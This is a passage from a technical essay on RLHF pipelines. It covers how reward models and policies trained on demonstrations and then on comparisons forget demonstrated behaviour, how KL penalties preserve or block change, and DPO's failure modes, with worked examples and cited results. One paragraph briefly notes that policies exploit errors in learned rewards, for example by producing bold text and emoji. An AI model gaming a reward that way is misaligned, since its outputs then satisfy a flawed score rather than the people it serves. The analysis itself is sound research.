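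Neural networks seldom give each property its own weight. Suppose the reward model computes two internal features, $u+s$ and $u$, and adds them with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$R = v_1(u+s) + v_2u = (v_1+v_2)\,u + v_1s$$

If stage one sets both weights to 1, uprightness counts for 2 and speed for 1, as before. Suppose the raters prefer slow carrying, and their answers imply a speed weight of −1. The feature $u$ is the same in every clip, so the comparisons change only $v_1$, from 1 to −1. The total weight on uprightness falls from 2 to 0, even though no rater has seen a tilted cup and training used no weight decay.

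If the raters had wanted more speed, the same connection would have raised the weight on uprightness. The direction of the side effect depends on how the network happens to combine properties. Decay towards the stage-one weights slows the change but does not prevent it, because the comparisons keep pushing $v_1$ down.

A developer could protect the preference for upright cups more directly by penalising changes in the reward model's scores on stored trajectories. Some of these trajectories must show tilted cups, such as the policy's early failures during inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations alone would not be enough, since they show only upright cups.

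### What experiments show about forgetting

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) provide the closest experimental evidence in *FLoRA*, where they call the problem catastrophic reward forgetting. They trained a simulated robot and its reward model to close a drawer, then fine-tuned the reward model on 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. Across states and actions sampled from the original policy, the fine-tuned model gave high rewards only in a narrow region. A policy trained on this reward learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but could fail to close it, for example by pushing the table instead.

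Their remedy freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each layer:

$$\psi_0 + \psi_B\psi_A$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the frozen weight matrix, and $\psi_B$ and $\psi_A$ are thin matrices that training can change. With the team's setting, a layer of 256 by 256 weights has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. Marta and colleagues report that the combined reward for the original task and the new style was on average 19.46% higher than with the methods they compared against. They single out the drawer task as one where the correction reduced forgetting.

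Freezing the weights lets a developer remove the correction and recover the original reward. The scores can still change while the correction is in place, because it applies to every input, including behaviour that no rater compared. The experiment shows that a small new dataset can damage a reward model, but the original model had also learned from comparisons, so the result may not hold for one learned from demonstrations.

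Language models trained with DPO have shown milder losses. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes training first on comparisons about harmlessness, then on comparisons about helpfulness. The second round reduced the average margin between the implicit rewards of harmless and rejected answers from 0.925 to 0.707, but the model still favoured the harmless answer in 61.4% of pairs. In other settings, later training left the earlier preference stable or even strengthened it, as shared features would allow. Here too, both rounds used comparisons, and the reward was implied by the policy, with no separate reward model.

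Ogurlu's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested demonstrations followed by comparisons. It used an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The demonstrations came from an imperfect expert that scored 474 on average. Fine-tuning the reward on 100 or 300 comparisons made it worse, and agents trained on the fine-tuned reward averaged only about 160.

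The cause of this large failure is unclear. Ogurlu suspects that the demonstrations had already produced a wrong reward, which then distorted learning in the comparison stage. If so, the model retained too much of what it had learned from the demonstrations. The thesis has no measurement that could distinguish this explanation from forgetting.

Brown and colleagues compare methods more broadly on four simulated control tasks. The table gives the average final score under the true reward, with standard errors. The two inverse reinforcement learning columns show results for the best of four settings for the number of training passes.

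| Task | Demonstrations alone | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,790 ± 162 | 4,960 ± 574 | 1,540 ± 374 |
| Cliff Walking | 849 ± 102 | −252 ± 2 | 1 ± 163 |
| Lunar Lander | −159 ± 18 | −163 ± 20 | −1,720 ± 548 |
| Ant | 1,780 ± 399 | 1,510 ± 491 | −766 ± 216 |

The two-stage runs did worse than demonstrations alone on every task, though the difference in Half Cheetah is within the error. They also did worse than comparisons alone on three tasks. Forgetting could produce this pattern, but so could the smaller amount of feedback, since the two-stage runs had half the demonstrations and half the comparisons of the single-source runs. The comparisons-only runs also used Brown and colleagues' own training loss, and the two-stage average for Cliff Walking leaves out 7 of 16 runs with extreme scores.

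The scale of the stage-one reward may also be a cause, since the unbounded loss in that stage can drive scores far apart. If the stage-one reward scores the worse of two clips ten points higher, training on comparisons may take many updates to reverse their order. Brown and colleagues did not report tests that would distinguish between these causes.

No published experiment appears to isolate forgetting in a reward model learned from demonstrations. A suitable test would have the reward model score the same pairs of trajectories before and after stage two. Some pairs would differ only in a property, such as the tilt of the cup, that the demonstrations showed and the comparisons held constant. Repeating the test with and without each regulariser would show which one caused any forgetting.

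### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

A reward model fitted to comparisons alone never receives the stage-one preference. In the cup example, $w_1$ starts near zero and comparisons between clips that all show an upright cup leave it there, so tilting gains about 0.5 in reward from the beginning. The cloned policy may still carry the cup upright at first, but reinforcement learning on this reward will favour tilting.

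One way to find out what the standard pipeline leaves unused is to learn a reward from the demonstrations and see whether it improves the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, did this for language models. Demonstrations contain no rejected answers, so the team used the model's own answers as the alternatives. Their method searches for a reward $r_\theta$ whose best policy makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, with a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy. As in the reward form of the pipeline, training alternates between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy. The reward update follows a gradient proportional to

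$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big]$$

Ziebart and colleagues used an update of this general form for taxi routes. The automatic labels in the Atari experiment relied on a similar contrast between expert and agent.

A small example from Li and colleagues shows how the result differs from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability and the only demonstration is the third. Supervised fine-tuning, run to its optimum, gives that answer a probability of 1. With rewards limited to the range from 0 to $R$, their method gives it

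$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

which is about 0.79 when $R/\beta = 2$. The other two answers keep about 0.11 each. This preserves some of the pretrained model's knowledge when the demonstrations are few.

They then trained only on the preferred answers from a public set of comparisons. On test pairs, supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answers a higher average log-probability than the preferred ones, while both versions of their method did the reverse. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, but length alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods, because all of them were tested on the same pairs. The preferred answers therefore contained information about quality that ordinary fine-tuning had not extracted.

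Li and colleagues also report an increase from 59.47% to 61.03% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. This gain is small, and the tests measure a model's abilities more than people's preferences.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained larger gains with a separate reward model. They paired each demonstration with an answer from the current policy, labelled the demonstration as better and fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained the policy to increase that reward and repeated the process.

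The first experiment used 10,000 summaries of online posts as demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter model. A language-model judge compared its summaries with those of the larger model that had written the demonstrations. The small model won 24% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 33% after reward learning and reinforcement learning. The reward model also became better at predicting human comparisons it had never trained on.

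The second experiment used UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on such dialogues. Two rounds of reward learning raised the model's leaderboard score from 60.03% to 62.76%. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60.

Zeng and colleagues tested the reward model separately on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher:

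| Category | Supervised fine-tuned start | Reward after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.29% | 79.61% |
| Difficult chat | 50.11% | 62.72% |
| Safety | 62.15% | 48.92% |
| Reasoning | 74.08% | 87.88% |
| Average | 55.91% | 69.78% |

The fall in safety shows how much such a reward depends on what the demonstrations contain. Everyday dialogues probably include few refusals of dangerous requests, so a model trained to recognise good conversation may reward a helpful answer to a dangerous request.

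In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed that gap with demonstrations of safe refusals. They trained a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm and used these models in reinforcement learning. They report that their system was safer than every method they compared it with, and no less useful. But the system also balanced the categories and weighted prompts by difficulty, so the overall result does not show how much the demonstration-based rewards contributed.

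The method of extracting the reward also matters. Zeng and colleagues compared theirs with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which applies the DPO loss to demonstrations and the model's own answers without a separate reward model. SPIN raised the MT-Bench score to 6.16 in its first round, but the score fell to 3.29 in the second, by which point SPIN's implicit reward scored only 38.89% on RewardBench. Li and colleagues found that the version of their method without a separate reward model is closely related to SPIN, so it may also be unstable.

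### How much of the gain was unused information

These experiments are good evidence that supervised fine-tuning leaves some of the information in the demonstrations unused. They are weaker evidence that the full pipeline does too, because the baselines had no preference training, and comparisons might supply the same information later. Zeng and colleagues leave combining their method with the usual RLHF pipeline to future work.

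The demonstration summaries came from a model that had already undergone RLHF on human comparisons, and ChatGPT had been through similar training. Both models' answers may therefore have reflected preferences that people had expressed in comparisons. A reward learned from ordinary human writing might reveal less about those preferences.

The gain may come partly from training on the model's own answers, and not only from the information in the new reward. A cloned policy trains only on situations that the demonstrator reached, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where further mistakes become more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length, so a text twice as long could have four times as much error. Sun and van der Schaar explain that letting the learner act during training can reduce this accumulation.

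Practice cannot explain the rise in RewardBench scores, because RewardBench tests how well the reward model judges fixed answers. The rise is therefore better evidence that the demonstrations contained unused information, at least for conversation and reasoning. It shows that the reward model can recognise good answers, but not that it has captured everything the demonstrators valued.

The reward also records only part of what the demonstrations show, because it learns from differences between the demonstrations and the model's own answers. Suppose the cloned robot already keeps the cup as upright as the demonstrators do. The two averages in the gradient then match for uprightness, and $w_1$ stays near zero. The robot carries the cup upright because the reference policy does, and the reward contains only corrections to the clone. A developer who used this reward without the reference policy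 would lose the preference for an upright cup.

### What starting from the fine-tuned model carries over

The usual reply to the objection that reward models leave information in the demonstrations unused is that they start from a network already trained on those demonstrations. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents this practice in a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. Its reward model, like InstructGPT's, is the fine-tuned model with a new output layer. It trains for one pass over 92,858 comparisons. The new layer's weights start out random, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of features the layer receives from the network.

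A reward model can keep useful abilities from the model it starts from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models that started from different training stages of the same model families and were trained on the same mix of comparisons. The starting stage affected the results, and some specific skills from earlier training seemed to carry over. For example, a network that has learned to solve equations may be better at judging a solution.

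*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same small set of comparisons for every starting model and found large differences in the final reward models. Some steps of earlier training improved the reward models, but others made them worse. Surprisingly, preference training of the starting model lowered the reward model's score on reasoning. The starting models had been through several kinds of training, so neither study isolates the effect of demonstrations.

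The inherited features also do not encode whether what they detect is good or bad. In the cup example, the new output layer gives any feature that detects tilt a random weight, which is as likely to reward tilting as to penalise it. Comparisons of upright clips do not correct this weight. Weight decay helps by shrinking it towards zero, but cannot make the model penalise tilting.

The results from Zeng and colleagues fit this account. Their reward model started from the fine-tuned Mistral model, but its score rose from 55.91% to 69.78% only after further training on demonstrations. If the starting score came from a new random layer, it is weak evidence about the features underneath, which may have contained much of what the reward model needed. But the model had not yet learned from the demonstrations how to turn those features into good scores.

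A more informative test would be to start two reward models from the same fine-tuned network and train both on the same comparisons, adding the demonstrations to the loss of only one. If both models were then equally accurate on the demonstrated properties, the inherited features and the comparisons would have been enough to learn those properties.

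## What a penalty for leaving the demonstration policy keeps and blocks

When the reward model learns from comparisons alone, the KL penalty is the main thing that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations throughout stage two. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which can be used to calculate how much demonstrated behaviour the penalty preserves and how much improvement it blocks.

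### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt $x$, stage two searches for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

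Solving for the reward gives the relation that DPO uses, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

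Suppose a user asks a language model whether they can drink alcohol with their tablets, but doesn't name the tablets. The demonstrators usually reassured such users, sometimes warned them, and almost never asked which tablets they meant. Raters prefer responses that ask, and the reward model has learned this preference.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | No penalty |
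|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.90 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Warn | 0.099 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask which tablets | 0.001 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the three multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20. Asking becomes about 17 times as common but still happens only 2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier for asking is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, and asking becomes the usual response.

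If one response is $k$ times less likely than another under the reference policy, it needs $\beta\ln k$ more reward to become equally likely. Asking is 900 times less likely than reassuring, so it needs 6.8 more reward at $\beta = 1$ and 1.7 more at $\beta = 0.25$. Its reward is 3 higher, so asking becomes the more likely response at $\beta = 0.25$ but not at $\beta = 1$.

A response with zero reference probability stays at zero, because zero times any finite multiplier is zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, point out that a language model's output layer never gives a probability of exactly zero. But they show that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy changes no response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, a response that starts at one in a billion can reach at most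 about one in 50 million.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood, which expresses how well each response agrees with the reward. A likelihood of this kind can't exceed 1, so they assume no reward is above zero. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the solution.

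In the tablets example, the rewards for reassuring, warning and asking become −3, −2 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.05, 0.14 and 1, which we can use as the probabilities of accepting each response. Out of 1,000 responses drawn from the reference policy, about 900 reassure, 99 warn and one asks. Accepting them at those rates leaves about 45 that reassure, 13 that warn and the one that asks. Those 59 responses have the proportions in the table, 0.76, 0.23 and 0.02.

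Sampling and discarding like this would be wasteful for long answers, so reinforcement learning instead adjusts the network's weights to bring its policy closer to $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. Korbak and colleagues use the pretrained model as the prior, but in the two-stage pipeline the prior comes from the demonstrations.

Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring response even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They attribute the success of penalised training to matching a target distribution, and cite related methods that do this without reinforcement learning and get comparable results. But they concede that the theory offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. The developer chooses the strength of the evidence, which in ordinary Bayesian inference comes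 from a model of how the data arose.

### A habit to stay near

DemPref also treats demonstrations as a prior, but over rewards instead of responses. If a person steers the robot round the dog's bed, DemPref gives more probability to rewards in which the bed matters. This changes the estimated value of every route, including routes in rooms where nobody gave a demonstration. The KL penalty discourages departures from the cloned policy without changing how the reward model scores the routes.

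In penalised training, more comparisons make the reward model more accurate but leave $\beta$ unchanged, so they do not weaken the prior. If the true rewards in the tablets example are 0, 1 and 3, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ asks about the tablets 2% of the time, even after unlimited comparisons. In DemPref, by contrast, enough comparisons can outweigh a misleading demonstration.

The number of demonstrations has no direct effect on the penalty. A policy cloned from ten recordings and one cloned from ten thousand result in the same penalty if they give the same probabilities. The developer may have good reason to trust the second more, but would have to choose a larger $\beta$ to reflect that.

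The penalty thus preserves the demonstrators' mistakes, such as the bad habit in the tablets example, along with their skill. But suppose the response with probability 0.001 is instead an answer full of bold text and emoji, and it scores 3 because the reward model is wrong. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention such formatting as a way that policies exploit learned rewards. The penalty still keeps the response at 2%, which is now desirable. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small divergence guarantees that the policy rarely exploits reward errors only if the reference policy rarely did so.

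Zhao and colleagues prove that the penalty can reduce the amount of feedback needed. Earlier analyses implied that reducing a policy's shortfall tenfold would take about 100 times as much feedback. With the penalty and a reference policy that has good coverage, about ten times as much is enough once the shortfall is small. But the same limitation applies, because the shortfall is measured against $\pi^*$, which still includes the demonstrators' habits. At $\beta = 1$, the policy would need less feedback to learn, but it would still learn to ask about the tablets 2% of the time.

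### Where the penalty applies

A language model trains on many prompts, so the full penalty is an average:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_2$ is the set of prompts used in stage two. A prompt outside this set adds nothing to the penalty, however much the policy's response to it changes. Such responses can change because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. For a robot, the penalty covers only the states it reaches during stage two. If all its practice is in the kitchen, the penalty does not measure whether it still slows down at the rug in the living room.

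In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) show how training on one kind of prompt can affect a model's behavior on another. They trained language models to handle dangerous requests safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the models diverged from their starting point, though larger models lost less. The mathematics training had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this loss a penalty measured only on mathematics prompts would have prevented.

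Even on the prompts it covers, the penalty for losing demonstrated behaviour can be small. The KL divergence averages over the current policy's responses, so a response that the policy has stopped giving contributes nothing directly. Suppose the reference policy gives a useful response 10% of the time, and the trained policy drops it and makes the others proportionally more likely. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.01 points of reward. Raising the probability of a new response from 0.001 to 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 0.037, more than three times as much.

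An average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. A divergence of 10 on 1% of the prompts raises the average by only 0.1.

Calculating the penalty requires only the probabilities from the two policies, not a rating, so a developer could extend it to the demonstration prompts without collecting new comparisons. Alternatively, the developer could mix the demonstrations themselves into stage two.

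### Varying the strength of the penalty

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model retained and how much it newly learned at different penalty strengths in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to find a path between two points in a network of 100 points with one-way links. In stage one, the model learned from valid paths for about a fifth of the connected pairs of points, with ten paths per pair. In stage two, it wrote its own paths and received a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one.

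When stage two used the same pairs as stage one, the model without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on them. But its paths became less varied until it produced only one for each pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs eventually declined. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

The team then dropped some of the demonstrated pairs from stage two and added new ones. Accuracy on the dropped pairs measured retention, and accuracy on the added pairs measured new learning. With no penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but kept forgetting the demonstrated ones. Stronger penalties held back new learning and could also limit improvement on pairs that neither stage had used. A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance.

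The penalty reduced forgetting on the demonstrated pairs even though training never calculated it on them, so its protection can extend beyond the prompts in stage two. All the pairs belonged to the same network, so preserving the model's knowledge of a link for one pair could help with another. Mathematics questions and dangerous requests have much less in common, so the protection may not carry over between them.

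The results also don't show how the penalty handles conflicts between demonstrators and raters. The rewards came from a program that checked the paths, not from human preferences, and the demonstrated paths were all valid. The experiment could therefore show whether the penalty preserved skill or slowed new learning, but not whether it preserved mistakes in the demonstrations. The best coefficient is also specific to this reward scale and small model.

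### Dropping the penalty in reasoning training

Some developers now omit the penalty when they train language models to reason with checkable rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the advice to omit it to two groups, who argue that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows this advice by setting $\beta$ to zero. However, the theoretical study *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) still includes a penalty for departing from a reference such as a fine-tuned model.

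The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the best policy is far from the starting one. If the demonstrations contain short answers and the problems need pages of working, the penalty discourages the longer answers that training is meant to produce. The penalty is also less necessary when a reliable checker supplies the reward, because the policy has fewer reward errors to exploit.

Without the penalty, PPO still limits the size of each update, and a developer can still stop training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites earlier evidence that, at a given distance, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. This suggests that stopping early could work about as well as the penalty. But small updates can add up to a large change over a long run, and training runs for reasoning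 are often long.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues for keeping a small penalty in such long runs. It suggests that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's team started from a model that already produced coherent reasoning and used $\beta = 0.0001$. They found that the penalty kept training stable and slowed the loss of the variety that GRPO relies on. When progress stalled, they also reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the trained one. Their final model scored 14.7% higher on mathematics than the starting model, but this gain came from the whole recipe, including several other changes to GRPO.

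The solution for $\pi^*$ suggests how even such a small coefficient could help. With checkable rewards, every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. At $\beta = 0.0001$, each correct answer gains a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$ over each wrong one, so the best policy almost never answers wrongly when it could answer correctly. But all correct answers gain the same factor, so their proportions relative to each other stay the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy solved a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, the best policy does too.

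Without the penalty, any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, even if it repeats the same answer every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that the penalty selects one of these policies. When the penalty is very small, the best policy can correct the mistakes that the checker detects while keeping habits from the demonstrations that don't affect the score, but a real training run may stop well before reaching that policy.

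The same small coefficient would be risky with a reward model learned from human comparisons, because such a model rarely gives two equally good answers exactly the same score. At $\beta = 0.0001$, an accidental difference of 0.01 would favour one of them by a factor of $e^{100}$, and the reference policy would hardly affect the choice. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference would favour it by only about 10%. Training on human preferences therefore needs a larger coefficient, which also preserves more of the demonstrators' mistakes.

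*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on dialogue with a learned reward and on programming with automatic tests. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward soon stopped rising. Without a penalty, the reward rose and then suddenly fell as the model's answers degenerated.

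In their alternative, the reference model corrects the current policy's answers with as few changes as possible. The policy then trains on the corrections that earn a higher reward than the original answers. In their tests, the reward kept rising without a collapse. However, the results with the fixed penalty depend on its coefficient, and a smaller coefficient might have allowed more progress before the reward levelled off.

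## How a policy forgets its demonstrations during preference training

A policy can lose demonstrated behaviour in stage two even if every rater would have approved of that behaviour. The KL penalty measures such losses only on the prompts or states encountered in stage two.

### Two losses, one set of weights

Both stages adjust the same weights, but they lower different losses on different data. If preference training moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the demonstration loss changes by about

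$$g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the demonstration loss at the end of stage one and $H$ describes its curvature. The first term depends on whether the movement goes uphill or downhill. But a long stage one ends near a low point of the loss, where $g$ is almost zero, so the second term decides the outcome. At a low point, that term cannot be negative. Preference training then leaves the demonstration loss unchanged or raises it, whichever way the comparisons push. The rise is small if the weights move in directions that hardly affect the demonstrated behaviour, and a large network has many such directions.

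Forgetting can therefore happen even when two objectives do not directly oppose each other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* provides some indirect evidence from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on two kinds of preference, one after the other. During the second stage, the gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition. Yet in one run the average margin for the first preference fell by 69%. The gradients were measured only on a set of added weights, about 1% of the model. Even with that many weights, unrelated directions are usually close to right angles anyway.

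### How DPO can make a good answer rarer

DPO has a further weakness, because its loss depends only on how the ratio of the policy's probabilities for two answers has changed. Suppose a user asks a language model whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat. One answer contains no cautions, another contains one, and a third contains three and hardly addresses the question. The demonstrator wrote the answer with one caution. A rater preferred it to the answer with none, and nobody compared the third answer with anything.

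Let the policy have a single weight $\theta$, and let the probability of each answer be proportional to $e^{\theta n}$, where $n$ is its number of cautions. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, which is also the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.1$. The preferred answer has more cautions than the rejected one, so DPO raises $\theta$:

| $\theta$ | No cautions (rejected) | One caution (preferred and demonstrated) | Three cautions (never compared) | DPO loss | Demonstration loss |
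|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 4.02 |

The DPO loss falls at every step, even though the probability of the answer that both people liked drops almost to zero. That answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one only because the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

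In this example, DPO's update has one part that favors the preferred answer and one that disfavors the rejected answer, and both change the same weight, $\theta$. The update raises $\theta$, which makes an answer more probable only if it contains more cautions than the policy's current average, 1.33 at the start. The preferred answer has one, so it loses probability from the first step. The same can happen in a large network because real pairs of answers share many words and features, though the extra weights may let the network raise the probability of the preferred answer alone.

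The implicit constraint in DPO doesn't prevent this, since the loss doesn't include the third answer. The explicit KL penalty in PPO would reflect the change, because it averages over answers the current policy produces.

### A theorem for the opposite order

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied whether training on one objective after another can ever satisfy both. They judge a policy by a weighted sum of its two losses:

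$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to the comparisons. The team proved that, for some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible value of this sum, no matter how long the two stages last.

The theorem covers training on preferences first and demonstrations second. This reverses common practice, but it does occur when a developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations. The proof uses a policy with one weight $\theta$ and two prompts. A comparison on the first prompt favours lower values of $\theta$, and a demonstration on the second favours higher values. The rater and the demonstrator don't contradict each other, since they respond to different prompts. The two training objectives conflict only because the same weight controls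 both answers.

In this example, the best compromise for $\lambda = 0.5$ is $\theta = -5$, but sequential training ends with $\theta \geq 0$. This makes the weighted loss at least 0.25 higher than its minimum. The published proof covers only this value of $\lambda$. The gap also appears at other values, because a longer second stage keeps raising $\theta$ while the best compromise stays fixed.

Training on the same example also fails in the common order, with supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The demonstrated answer has probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$. About 610 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with a step size of 1, raise $\theta$ to 10 and the probability to 99.3%. DPO now uses the fine-tuned policy as its reference, so with $\beta = 1$ its loss is a mirror image of the demonstration loss. Another 610 steps therefore bring $\theta$ back to exactly 0 and the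 probability back to 50%, erasing the effect of the demonstration. At $\theta = 5$, the policy would have given the demonstrated answer 92% of the time and predicted the rater's choice with 92% confidence.

The argument therefore proves that sequential training can fail in the usual pipeline, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A real network has billions of weights and may be able to fit both the demonstrations and the preferences.

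Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to train on both datasets throughout. Before each update, ALRIGHT draws a batch of comparisons with probability $\lambda$ and a batch of demonstrations otherwise. On average, its updates lower the weighted sum of the two losses. They prove that, for policies that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This expression falls from 0.092 at 10,000 steps to 0.014 at a million.

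MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its lowest value, multiplies each gap by that objective's weight, and updates the policy on the objective with the larger weighted gap. This requires estimates of both lowest values, which the team obtained by training a separate model on each objective.

### What the experiments compared

The team tested these methods with demonstrations from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and with human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the demonstrations and the preferences in both orders, and each time the last stage had the dominant effect on the final model. The model favoured the demonstrations when they came last, even after five passes through the comparisons and only one through the demonstrations. When the preferences came last, sequential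 training reached a better preference loss than the joint methods, but its demonstration loss was no better and often worse.

This is the most direct evidence that the theorem's conclusion applies to the common order, since it measures the fit to the demonstrations themselves. For Llama-3-8B, where demonstrations also came first, the joint methods reached a similar or better balance of the two losses. The more striking results for that model came from two other tests:

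| Method | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | MMLU, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

In place of $\lambda$, the sequential runs varied how four passes were split between the demonstrations and the comparisons: three and one, two and two, or one and three. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, vary by at most about three points, and which method scores higher depends on the setting, so they are weak evidence about forgetting.

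The win rates differ far more, but they don't directly measure memory of the demonstrations. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the answers raters had preferred, using prompts from the preference dataset. The sequential models had finished their training on this kind of prompt and still did worst, possibly because preference training replaced the thorough answers they had learned from the demonstrations with the brief, chatty style of the preference data. In a separate sample with three passes of each kind of training, the sequential model answered a question about fishing tackle boxes with a few jokes about worms, while ALRIGHT listed hooks, sinkers and line.

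Other features of the experiment also favoured joint training. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the demonstrations, and may have rated long, GPT-4-style answers higher regardless of quality. The joint runs could stop early once they reached a benchmark set by a previous ALRIGHT run, whereas the sequential runs always went to the end. The sequential win rates also don't fit the simple account that more preference training erases more of the demonstrations, since the run with only one pass through the comparisons did worst.

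### A model that stopped finishing its answers

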